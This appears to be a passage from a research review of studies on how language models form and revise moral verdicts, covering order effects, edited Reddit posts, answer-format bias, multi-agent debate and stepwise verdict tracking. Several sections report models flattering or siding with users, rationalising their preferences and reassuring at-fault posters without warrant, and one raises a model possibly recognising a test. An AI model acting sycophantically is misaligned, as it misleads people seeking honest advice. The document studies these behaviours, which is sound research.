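In most of these experiments the important detail is easy to find, but in real accounts it is mixed in with many others. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons and reach a conclusion. Nearly 600 people then compared pairs of responses, some written by models and some by members of the public.

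Four of the models beat the public at picking out the relevant features of 12 vignettes from published research, and none did worse. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant features with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded language. On these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the public at picking out the relevant features, while the other three did about as well. The fitted scores imply that Claude's response had a 53% chance of beating the public's on the published vignettes and a 41% chance on the new scenarios. None of the models was significantly worse at drawing an overall conclusion.

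The comparison was demanding because the researchers chose the best of several human responses to each case. GPT-4o also helped rewrite the new scenarios, which may have made them easier for that model. Still, the results suggest that a late fact might also fail to change a verdict because the model doesn't pick it out from the details around it. Researchers can check for this by giving the model the full story at once, with all its irrelevant details, and asking which facts matter.

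### The same facts, told differently

Verdicts also change when the facts do not. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 assigned the fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then edited the posts in three ways:

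- Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather.
- Persuasion cues added a line that might shift the blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".
- Point-of-view shifts retold the story in the third person, or kept the first person but dropped the forum's jargon.

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. Its first column shows how often three runs on an unedited post failed to agree.

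| Model | Three runs disagree | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point-of-view shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits do little more than random variation between runs. That may understate their effect slightly. The first column counts a post if any of the three runs differs, whereas the other columns compare one new run with the most common of the three original verdicts. If a model wavers between two verdicts, a single new run will differ from the most common one between a third and two-thirds as often as three runs disagree. Across the four models that is roughly 3% to 6%, somewhat below the 7.5% for surface edits.

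The point-of-view figure is clearly larger than random variation would produce, but narration may not explain all of it, because the researchers also adapted the instructions to each format. A shift to the third person can also change how intentional an act seems or how sympathetic the narrator is. Changing the instructions alone also had a large effect. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, changed 22.5%. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, had a flip rate of 19.4% across changes to the instructions.

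Persuasion cues are harder to classify because some contain evidence. For example, if the narrator has reacted this way before, that is a reason to think worse of them. Across all the posts, adding a line in which the narrator defended themselves raised the share of verdicts against them by 1.9 percentage points, so the models did not simply side with the user. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. When the edited version ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

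Across all the edits to the posts, the models changed 54.0% of verdicts that had blamed no one and 50.6% of those that had blamed everyone, compared with 29.8% of verdicts against the narrator and 8.9% of verdicts against the other party. A model was also more likely to change its verdict after an edit if its verdicts on the original post had varied across repeated runs. This complicates research on order, because an experimenter looking for a case in which order could matter will naturally choose one with strong considerations on both sides, and verdicts on such cases may be unstable under any edit.

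### The order of the answer options

Part of the instability comes from the answer format. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, using ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations. Some of these models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, were newer than any in the other studies here. The models answered separately whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it, with "yes" and "no" printed in both orders.

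A consistent model that says yes to "do you approve?" should say no to "do you oppose?". The study measures departures from this with a contrast that runs from −1, for a model that always says no, to +1, for one that always says yes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the contrast was −0.91 when "yes" came first. Testing both orders splits that figure into two parts:

−0.91 = −0.70 (pull towards the word "no") − 0.21 (pull towards the last-printed option)

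When "no" comes first, the second part changes sign, so the contrast is −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49. The model still favours "no", but much less than when "no" comes last. In the yes/no test, every sizable position effect among the Claude models favoured the last option, while both Gemini configurations favoured the first. The same model could lean the other way in a different format, such as one with different labels.

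Swapping the options doesn't reveal every bias. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna had a yes/no contrast close to zero, but when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whichever label stood for it. Reasoning reduced some of these biases and left others in place.

The models' ratings were fairly steady, even though their yes/no answers were not. The models also rated each course of action on scales with different ranges, wordings and directions, and the study combined these ratings into a position between −1 and +1. Positions from equivalent versions of the scale typically differed by only 0.10 to 0.21, while some of the yes/no biases approached the maximum of 1. Decisions that the models stated in their own words agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). The yes/no biases were largest on dilemmas where a model's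 ratings showed it was nearly undecided, which fits the finding that shared-blame verdicts on Reddit posts change easily.

In a study of order, a fixed answer format can hide a difference between two sequences, though it cannot create one by itself. If a model says "no" almost regardless of the case, moving a consideration from the start to the end is unlikely to change its answer.

### What an order effect has to exceed

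Newer models give steadier verdicts when the same prompt is repeated. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, three times each. The yes/no verdict varied across repeats on zero to seven scenarios, depending on the model and whether reasoning was on. Paraphrasing changed the verdict on at most one of ten pairs, too small a sample for a precise rate. Turning reasoning on changed 1% to 9% of verdicts, so tests that vary the order have to keep this setting fixed.

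Together with the Reddit results, these figures suggest rough thresholds for attributing changed verdicts to order. If reordering a story changes fewer than about 10% of verdicts, a repeated run or a light edit might change as many. If reordering also alters the narration or the instructions, even a 25% change may not show an effect of order. Neither threshold is reliable for evenly balanced cases, where an edit can flip more than half the verdicts. The best comparison is therefore a control on the same cases and models, with repeated runs and rewordings that keep the original order. Experiments that move considerations between the turns of a conversation need the same control.

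Ratings allow a finer test, but they also vary with the form of the question. Switching between equivalent rating scales can shift them by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1, or 5% to 10% of its length. In Leloup and colleagues' experiment, swapping intention and outcome moved people's ratings by no more than about 5% of the scale. An effect that small in a model could be hidden by the differences between equivalent scales unless the experimenter averages over several of them.

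The direction of flips can reveal an order effect even when their number does not. Random flips go both ways and largely cancel, whereas a primacy or recency effect pushes verdicts towards whichever side has the favoured position. If 8% of verdicts flip at random, with either direction equally likely, the net change across 1,000 independent cases will usually stay within about two percentage points of zero. Across 50 cases, it can easily reach eight points. A large study can therefore detect an order effect well below the 10% threshold if it has ruled out a consistent effect of wording, but in a small study, noise could look like primacy or recency.

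## Conversations that present the same moral considerations in different orders

In a 2026 study, Tennant and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks for advice on a dilemma and raises one consideration for an act and one against it. The sample was large enough to detect an order effect smaller than the noise in individual verdicts. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and three models from early 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. All four had reasoning enabled.

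### How the conversations worked

The 200 dilemmas came from an existing collection called MoReBench. Half are everyday problems, and half are riskier decisions that an AI agent might face. In one everyday problem, someone with little money needs supplies for a charity event and finds cheap ones at a dollar store. Buying them would let the event go ahead, but they were made in sweatshops.

The user's messages follow a script, and the model replies freely. In the single-turn version, the first message contains the scenario and both considerations. The model replies, the user asks "So what do I do?", and the model's answer is its final verdict. In the multi-turn version, the first message contains the scenario and only one consideration, so the model can give an intermediate verdict based on that consideration alone. The user then raises the other consideration, the model replies again, and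 the user asks the final question.

Every dilemma appeared in both orders and both formats. The researchers also varied what view the user stated (none, for or against) and what the user added before the final question (nothing, a relevant constraint, an irrelevant remark, or either of those in capital letters). That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60 versions of each dilemma, or 12,000 conversations per model.

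To compare the replies, Tennant and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate each one from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

| Rating | What the reply recommends |
|---|---|
| 1 | Doing the act even more firmly or sooner than the user proposed |
| 0.75 | Doing it as proposed |
| 0.5 | Doing most of it, or a weaker version |
| 0.25 | Doing part of it, or putting it off before doing it |
| 0 | Doing it under some conditions but not others |

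Two people also rated 50 replies from each model. They agreed exactly with each other in 94% of cases, and the judge model agreed exactly with them in 86%. The judge's mistakes are unlikely to have created an order effect, because it saw the scenario, the proposed act and the reply but not the rest of the conversation. Its mistakes matter more for comparisons between models, because the judge was a Gemini model and rated Gemini replies.

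The scale also combines how firmly a model recommends an act with how much of the act it recommends. Advice to report a problem privately instead of publicly gets 0.25 even if the model gives it firmly. A drop from 0.75 to 0.25 can therefore reflect a shift to a compromise rather than a less firm recommendation.

### Recency between messages, but not within one

When the two considerations came in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to the later one. The table shows the factor by which the odds of a higher rating rise when the consideration for acting comes last instead of first. A factor of 1 means order makes no difference.

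| Model | Both considerations in one message | Considerations in separate messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.02 | 1.66 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.04 | 1.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.04 | 1.48 |

Every effect in the right-hand column is statistically significant, and none in the middle column is. A factor of 1.66 would raise a 50% chance of a rating above a given point on the scale to 62%.

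Most of the recency effect came from late considerations against acting. Presenting the consideration against acting in a second message, rather than everything in one message, lowered the ratings of all four models. Presenting the consideration for acting in a second message clearly raised the ratings of only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.6, a late consideration against acting cut the odds of a higher rating by 28%, while a late one in favour raised them by 2%.

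Reversing the order also flipped the verdict between recommending the act and advising against it in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. That figure is hard to interpret by itself because Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, so they could not measure how often a verdict would flip if the same conversation were repeated unchanged. They also chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts blaming everyone or no one often changed after small edits. The flip rate also doesn't reflect the size of the change, since a move from 0.25 to −0.25 counts as a flip but a larger move from 1 to 0.25 does not.

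The direction of the changes is better evidence of an order effect. Random changes would favour the first consideration about as often as the last, but all four models tended to favour the last in both sets of dilemmas. The statistical analysis assumes that order has the same effect in every dilemma, which may make the results look more certain than they are, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for such a consistent pattern.

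The effect may be strongest just after the last consideration. The averages in the table include conversations in which the user added a constraint or a remark before the final question. Tennant and colleagues also compared the ratings just before that addition. In the AI-risk dilemmas, the factor at that point was 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.9 for GPT-5.4 Pro. For Claude it was 1.5, which was not significant. These figures come from a separate analysis, so they are only roughly comparable with those in the table.

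People show a similar pattern. In Qiao and Lagnado's first study, only those who judged the evidence piece by piece showed clear recency. In models, though, the format of the conversation might be enough to produce it. The first consideration shares a message with the scenario, while the last has its own message, so a model that concentrates on the newest message would favour the last consideration. An experimenter could test this by giving the scenario first and then each consideration in its own message. Tennant and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that models are poor at tracking a changing state, but that is a claim about their internal workings.

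Presenting the considerations over several messages instead of one, in the same order, changed 10% to 24% of verdicts. These changes may come from the earlier exchanges themselves rather than the late arrival of a consideration, since exchanges can shift a verdict even when they add no facts. When Hosseini and colleagues asked their questions about the two kidney patients in fresh conversations, models chose between the patients at random in 64% of trials, compared with 83% when the conversation included their earlier answers. Ratings of responsibility for the unhealthy habit averaged 0.39 points lower on a five-point scale in the fresh conversations.

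### A late constraint and a remark about the weather

In some conversations, the user added a new constraint before the final question. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these messages, following instructions to add a time limit or physical obstacle that counted against the model's latest advice. In the dollar-store case, the user learns that the charity's main donor, who publicly boycotts the store, is already waiting at the venue. One researcher read 200 of these messages and judged them all relevant and natural.

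In the everyday dilemmas, the constraint moved final ratings by up to 0.66 on average, a third of the scale. Claude's ratings moved less than the other models', by up to 0.40. In the AI-risk dilemmas, Claude's ratings moved only about 0.15 when the constraint favoured acting, although they still responded to constraints against acting. Claude showed the same pattern when the constraint was replaced with a newly mentioned person who would be affected.

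That asymmetry could be a sensible policy. An AI agent that acts wrongly under a deadline may cause harm it cannot undo, so it might reasonably require more evidence before acting than before holding back. The asymmetry could also mean that the models revise their verdicts too little. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because no model received the constraint in the opening message.

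When the user made an irrelevant remark, such as a comment on the beautiful weather, average ratings changed by no more than 0.03. Capital letters made no difference. Tennant and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any difference below 0.20 as negligible, a generous threshold, but the differences were far smaller than that. The remarks were an easy test, however, because they plainly changed the subject. Kilov and colleagues found that some models had more trouble when irrelevant details were part of the story itself.

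### Has Claude revised too little, or has the user run out of excuses?

One conversation shows how hard it is to judge how much a model should revise its verdict. A guest at an island resort asks Claude Opus 4.6 whether to expose the management's unethical practices, and mentions that they could keep enjoying their holiday instead. Claude calls this a weak reason for silence. The guest then reveals that the resort exploits local people and destroys the environment, and Claude urges them to act.

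The next turn introduces the constraint that the guest is leaving in two hours, the resort monitors its Wi-Fi, and armed guards search the devices and luggage of everyone who leaves. The guest asks whether the only rational choice is to delete everything and drop the idea. Claude advises them to stay safe, memorise the details and report the resort once they are home. It also complains that each round of the conversation has "escalated constraints to justify inaction".

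Claude changed its advice about today because the guards make it dangerous to send or carry evidence. It still recommends exposing the resort, since the guards do not make it wrong to speak up next week. A model can accept the fact in the guest's message and reject the conclusion, which does not follow from it, so a small change in the verdict seems fair here.

Claude's suspicion of the guest is harder to justify. It was right in one sense, because another model had written the message to change Claude's mind. But a sincere guest who had just found out about the searches could only have mentioned them late, and would have looked equally evasive. Whether suspicion is reasonable depends on how often obstacles raised late are excuses rather than real discoveries, which cannot be determined from this conversation. Tennant and colleagues also raise the possibility that Claude recognised the conversation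 as a test.

A new version of the conversation that mentions the guards in the first message would show what Claude advises when it knows about them from the start. A second new version that mentions them late but leaves out the plea to give up would separate the effect of learning about the guards from the effect of the plea.

The same problem comes up in real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 18% of the conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the others. One form of pushback was "a flood of one-sided detail". The company used such patterns to train Claude Opus 4.7, which showed half as much sycophancy as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice. But a late detail can be one-sided and still true, and the analysis did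 not test whether the newer model still changes its advice when a late detail warrants it.

Making models less sycophantic may also make them less responsive to trustworthy sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models factual multiple-choice questions along with a suggested answer that differed from the model's own and was correct for half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also disregarded most suggestions from trustworthy sources. Telling models not to be sycophantic made them less responsive to both users and trustworthy sources.

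These were questions of fact, and Shapira and colleagues did not find consistent evidence that the same mechanism makes models validate users' moral views. The result still means that a low sycophancy score alone should not count as evidence that a model revises well. *BASIL* (2025) proposes a more direct test, which compares each change in a model's beliefs with the change Bayes' rule would require. In most of the models it tested, sycophancy significantly increased errors when the model was already over-revising. But if a model is under-revising, pressure from the user could bring it closer to the right answer.

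The conversations in Tennant and colleagues' study also had at most five turns, which could hide effects that build up. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over conversations with five replies, 6% of the failures occurred in the first reply and nearly a third in the fifth. Longer conversations could also reveal models going back and forth between verdicts, which Tennant and colleagues did not measure.

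### When the user offers an opinion

A bare statement of opinion gives a model much less reason to change its verdict than a new fact, which can make a different verdict right. Tennant and colleagues tested the effect of an opinion by fixing the model's first reply as "Well, what do you think you should do?" and having the user answer that they should, or should not, perform the act.

Both Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro shifted towards the user's opinion by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude showed no significant shift. The difference reached 1.5 on some dilemmas, but some of that could be noise because each conversation was run only once. The largest average shift was about a fifth of the 0.66 that a new constraint could produce. These models therefore responded much more to new reasons than to the user's opinion, although the comparison is imperfect because the opinion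 came near the start and the constraint near the end.

A small shift is not obviously wrong, because the user may know things about the situation that they have not mentioned and will often have to live with the decision. Tennant and colleagues argue that a model should nonetheless offer the best arguments available rather than look for ones that support the user's preference. They looked for signs of such rationalisation and found them most often in the reply straight after the user gave a view. One reply explained why time pressure absolved the user of "sweatshop guilt". But the judge model also flagged this kind of language in conversations where the user gave no view, so pleasing the user cannot be its only cause.

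Sycophancy is one possible explanation for the recency effect, because a user who ends on a reason against acting may seem to be leaning that way, and a sycophantic model would follow. Two results count against it as the main explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 showed recency although its verdicts did not shift significantly towards the user's stated view. The effect also persisted when the user had stated a view outright, which should have made any hint from the order less important. Sycophancy could still contribute, especially in the other three models, and even a model trained to resist explicit opinions might not resist hints.

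Even a shift towards the user's opinion is not always an attempt to please. Shapira and colleagues told four models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6) in one condition that the user would see their answer and in another that only an independent grader would. A false claim from the user had about the same effect in both conditions. The models seemed to treat the claim as evidence and give it too much weight.

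### Opinions further from the model's own

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, measured how far models move when shown an argument for a different verdict. They gave 78 moral dilemmas to eight models released between mid-2024 and 2026. Each dilemma had two options and a scale from 1 (strongly prefer A) to 7 (strongly prefer B). They recorded how likely each model was to choose each number, then showed it the dilemma again with a reminder of its answer and an argument for a number on the other side of the scale. If a model first answers 2 and the argument favours 6, a shift in its average answer from 2 to 3 closes a quarter of the 4-point gap.

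| Model | Share of the gap closed, 1–2 points away | Share of the gap closed, 4–6 points away |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 40% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 13% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 12% |

For seven of the eight models, the share fell as the gap grew, and the drop was statistically significant for five. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose. A smaller share of a larger gap can still be a larger movement. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 would move 0.94 points towards an opinion two points away and 0.65 points towards one five points away, but GPT-5.4-mini would move 0.86 points at a distance of two and 1.2 points at a distance of five.

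In five of the models, the chance of choosing the exact number that the argument favoured changed trend at a fairly clear distance, between 2.3 and 4.5 points, instead of declining gradually. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose that number when it was four or more points away, although its average answer still moved towards it.

Weak arguments do not seem to explain why influence falls with distance. Another model rated how persuasive each argument was without knowing its distance, and adjusting for these ratings and other features of the arguments changed the effect by no more than 19%. The model's starting point could also matter, because a gap of six points is possible only if the model started at one end of the scale, where its verdict may be firmer. After Wang and Koch adjusted for this and for the model's initial confidence, the influence of arguments still fell with distance in most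 models.

This result does not establish that models revise too little when a story calls for a complete reversal, because the arguments contained opinions and reasons rather than new facts about the case. If a model has already considered a dilemma, one more argument may not justify a large change, whereas learning that the houses were on fire does. A separate test would be needed to measure how distance affects responses to late facts. The pattern may also not be specific to moral questions. Wang and Koch found no consistent effect of distance on factual questions, but they used only 17 questions, each with two possible answers, and the models were confident of the right answer from the start.

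Their second experiment gives another reason to doubt that sycophancy explains most revisions. They told the models that a position they had not chosen was an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to prefer that position in 91% of cases when it was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 13%, 11% and 8%. No model favoured the user's supposed answer significantly more than its own, although one would expect that if the models were mainly trying to please the user.

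The number of opponents also affects a model's confidence in its verdict. In a third experiment, a model gave a verdict, read arguments from three copies of itself that took assigned positions, and judged again. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, on average became more confident in their first verdict even when two of the three copies opposed it. When all three copies opposed it, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max became less confident. The smaller Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 steadily lost confidence as the number of opposing copies grew.

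### Who speaks first in a debate

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) is a larger test of how different models respond to each other's opinions. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated in pairs about 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Sachdeva and van Nuenen also used in their study of edited posts. They chose the posts that had divided commenters most. The three models do not reason before answering and are now much weaker than the strongest models.

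In one format, both models independently gave a verdict and an explanation. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and judged again, for up to four rounds. The instructions were to look for the correct verdict and not to change a verdict merely to agree.

The published revision rates cover all posts, including those on which the models agreed at once and had nothing to revise. Dividing these rates by the share of posts on which the models initially disagreed gives a better idea of how readily each model changed its verdict.

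| Debate | Disagreed at first | Revision rate, all posts | Revision rate after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 33.9% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | Claude 83%, GPT 9% |
| Claude and Gemini | 47.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | Claude 73%, Gemini 71% |
| GPT and Gemini | 46.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | GPT 1%, Gemini 89% |

GPT-4.1 appears very resistant to changing its verdicts here, but it behaved quite differently when the models spoke in turn. When Claude spoke first and GPT saw its verdict before answering, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time. When GPT spoke first, they did so only about 40% of the time. They had agreed on 66% of posts when answering independently, so seeing the other's verdict made GPT more likely to agree and Claude less likely. Gemini also agreed in the first round in about 90% of debates when it spoke second.

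Speaking order could affect a group's verdict. In three-way debates, the models cleared the narrator in more than 70% of cases when GPT went first and Claude last, but GPT's influence disappeared when Claude spoke second. Changing who speaks first also changes what the models say to each other, so this is not strictly an order effect. Even so, anyone who asks several models for a joint verdict should vary the speaking order.

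GPT-4.1 may have followed others until it had a verdict of its own and then defended it. A statistical analysis by Sachdeva and van Nuenen seems to support this. The odds that GPT would choose a verdict were about eight times higher if it had chosen the same one in the previous round, compared with about four times for Claude and three times for Gemini. But the analysis does not account for a model having a settled view of a particular post. If GPT would have blamed the narrator every time it read that post, it would repeat its verdict across rounds even if the earlier verdict had no influence on it.

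## Experiments that ask for a verdict after each instalment

Researchers can ask a model for a verdict after every instalment, which produces a trajectory of verdicts and shows whether the model responded to new information. Suppose a model finishes the story of the burning houses 60% sure that the man did wrong. It may have been 95% sure before it learned of the fires, or 60% sure all along. The model responded to the fires only in the first case, but researchers can't tell the two cases apart from the final verdict alone.

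Stated answers would not show this change, because a model would answer that the man did wrong whether it gave that verdict a probability of 95% or 60%. Some researchers therefore read the model's probabilities directly. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word before it produces one, so on a multiple-choice question the probabilities of "A" and "B" measure how strongly it favours each verdict.

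A trajectory doesn't by itself show whether the model revised well, because moral cases rarely have an agreed figure for how far each instalment should move the verdict. Questions with known answers have a drawback too. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* that results on these questions mix a model's skill at the task with the consistency of its beliefs.

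### Reddit posts in instalments

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tracked verdicts on 100 posts from the same Reddit forum as the studies of edited posts and of debates between models. It tested seven open models from 2024: Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and models with more of them are usually more capable. All seven models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

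Claude Opus 4.6 cut each post into instalments, typically eight, and separated what people did from their reasons, so "I kicked them out because they were disrespectful" became two instalments. It also labelled each instalment, read alone, as favouring the poster, counting against the poster or neutral.

After every instalment, the researchers asked the model whether the poster was in the wrong and recorded the probability of each answer, averaged over both answer orders. They then deleted the question, so no intermediate verdict remained in the model's context.

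The instalments came in two formats. In passive reading, the model was told to judge the situation. It saw the post's title and then one instalment at a time, with "Noted" in place of its replies. In active conversation, a second copy of the same model played the poster and rephrased each instalment, while the model being tested replied as an adviser. The adviser was told to ask questions, point out what the poster might be missing and not simply agree. The simulated poster was neutral, conceding (feeling guilty) or defending (insisting they had done nothing wrong).

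### A lean towards the poster

The models gave a lower probability of fault in conversation than in passive reading. The gap was widest early on, when the instalments mostly set the scene. The largest models favoured the poster most strongly at first, but less so as more evidence arrived, while smaller models tended to keep their initial bias.

This lean made verdicts less accurate when the Reddit community had found the poster at fault and more accurate when it had not. When Samanta and colleagues weighted the two groups of posts equally, the gains and losses in accuracy largely cancelled out, and only Qwen 14B and 32B became clearly less accurate overall. For the other five models, measuring only overall accuracy at the end would have shown little effect of conversation.

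One post shows how much a trajectory can add. A worker at a brewery takes damaged cans home although the boss has forbidden it, and the simulated poster gradually admits this and expresses guilt. These are the successive probabilities that the poster was at fault:

- **Llama 70B:** 1.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.0
- **Llama 8B:** 0.44, 0.02, 0.01, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.06

The larger model's verdict went from certain blame to certain innocence and back to certain blame. Given a similar admission, the smaller model generated the reply "I'm not judging you for this" to the poster.

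The changes are smaller when averaged over all the posts. The table gives the average probability of fault at the first and last readings when the simulated poster was neutral. Each first reading is the published final figure minus the published change.

| Model | Posters at fault | Posters not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.44 → 0.45 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.34 → 0.23 | 0.38 → 0.35 |
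| Qwen 7B | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.12 → 0.15 |
| Llama 8B | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.63 → 0.16 | 0.46 → 0.07 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.38 → 0.24 | 0.33 → 0.16 |
| Llama 70B | 0.63 → 0.36 | 0.46 → 0.06 |

Llama 70B became less inclined to blame either group but better at telling them apart. The difference between its two averages grew from 0.17 to 0.30. Qwen 14B moved even further from blame, and its difference shrank from 0.17 to 0.09. A model's verdicts can therefore change a lot while its ability to distinguish between cases either improves or worsens.

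Even Llama 70B's final verdict averaged only 0.36 for posters who were at fault. Its verdict on the brewery worker jumped between 0 and 1, so this average may combine confident final verdicts of blame with confident final verdicts of innocence.

Each model's first reading is the same, to within 0.01, whether the simulated poster was neutral, conceding or defending, but it usually differs between the two groups of posts. The model must therefore have seen something specific to the post before the simulated poster's first message, most likely the title. Titles on this forum tend to name the act, so part of the early drop in blame could come from the model reading harmless background after an incriminating title.

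### What the models told the poster

For the posts where the poster was at fault, Samanta and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 check every reply for 12 behaviours. One was pushing back when posters rightly blamed themselves, which occurred in 6% to 20% of replies to posters who conceded fault, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of replies to other posters.

The models adapted to each style of poster. On average, they praised the poster's character in 19% of replies to conceding posters, 13% to neutral ones and 7% to defending ones. They showed more sympathy at the other party's expense to defending posters than to conceding ones. For every style, 14% to 19% of replies shifted responsibility to a third party.

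A sympathetic reply early in the story may be fair given what is known so far, so the grader also noted whether the instalments revealed up to that point supported each one. When the poster was defending, it judged that 72% of the instances of siding with the poster or offering emotional support were unwarranted, compared with 60% for neutral posters and 56% for conceding ones.

The poster's style affected the verdicts less than it affected the replies. Final probabilities of fault differed between styles by up to about 0.15 within a group of posts, and the differences in overall accuracy were within the margin of error. But only 14 of the 100 posters were at fault, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on blame. A model can comfort a poster while assigning them a high probability of fault, so the replies and the probabilities need to be measured separately.

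In one of the published examples, a poster who texted someone in the middle of the night apologises, and Llama 3B answers, "I don't want you to feel like you did something wrong, because you didn't". The probability it assigns to the poster being at fault falls from 0.46 to 0.25 over the conversation. However, the simulated poster seems to be apologising to the model as if it had received the texts, and the model thanks the poster for "recognizing how I might feel". The reassurance may come partly from two copies of a small model mixing up their roles.

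### Does the early lean cause the late verdict?

The experiment does not establish that the smaller models' persistent lean is early commitment, although it resembles it. When posters were at fault, 26% of the instalments in the first third of the story counted against them, compared with 54% in the last third. A low early probability of fault was therefore often reasonable, and a careful reader would be expected to raise it later.

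Samanta and colleagues kept the instalments in narrative order. A model that blamed a poster too little at the end may have underweighted the late evidence, or it may have been reluctant to blame anyone, whatever the evidence. Moving the damaging instalments to the start, while keeping the order of events clear, would separate these explanations. The model would then blame the poster more if it favours early information, but its verdict would stay the same if it is simply lenient.

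Passive reading is a partial control. The evidence comes in the same order there, so its order alone cannot explain the gap between the formats. Several other things differed, though:

- The instructions asked for a judgment in one format and a conversation in the other.
- The title stayed in view during passive reading, but apparently not during conversation.
- The simulated poster reworded the evidence and sometimes revealed a fact a turn or two away from its intended place. This happened to 3% of facts with the Qwen models and 15% with the Llama models.
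- A conversation stopped early if, after the first few messages, the simulated poster used a phrase such as "what do you think". Any remaining instalments never arrived, and when the poster was at fault these were often the damaging ones.

The model's own sympathetic replies are therefore only one possible cause of the lean. Each model talked to a copy of itself, so the smaller models had less capable partners, which complicates the comparison between sizes. Conversation also made five of the seven models less confident of the correct level of urgency in a parallel test of medical triage, which involved no question of blame.

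The largest models provide some evidence against early commitment. They leaned most strongly towards the poster early on, but also corrected that lean the most. Llama 70B blamed the brewery worker with complete confidence after three readings of zero. The smaller models are harder to interpret. Llama 8B finished at 0.24 for posters at fault and 0.23 for the rest, so it may have been unable to tell the two groups apart. Before attributing this result to early commitment, one would have to show that the model can distinguish them when it reads a whole post in a single fresh prompt. Samanta and colleagues ran this kind of control in a separate coin-flipping task, where the difference between formats was largest for small models.

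These posts also have no exact Bayesian answer, because nobody knows how probable each instalment would be if the poster were at fault. The researchers therefore compared the models' probabilities with the forum's most popular verdict. This is a reasonable check on the final answer, but it treats a narrow majority like a unanimous one and gives no target for the probabilities after earlier instalments.

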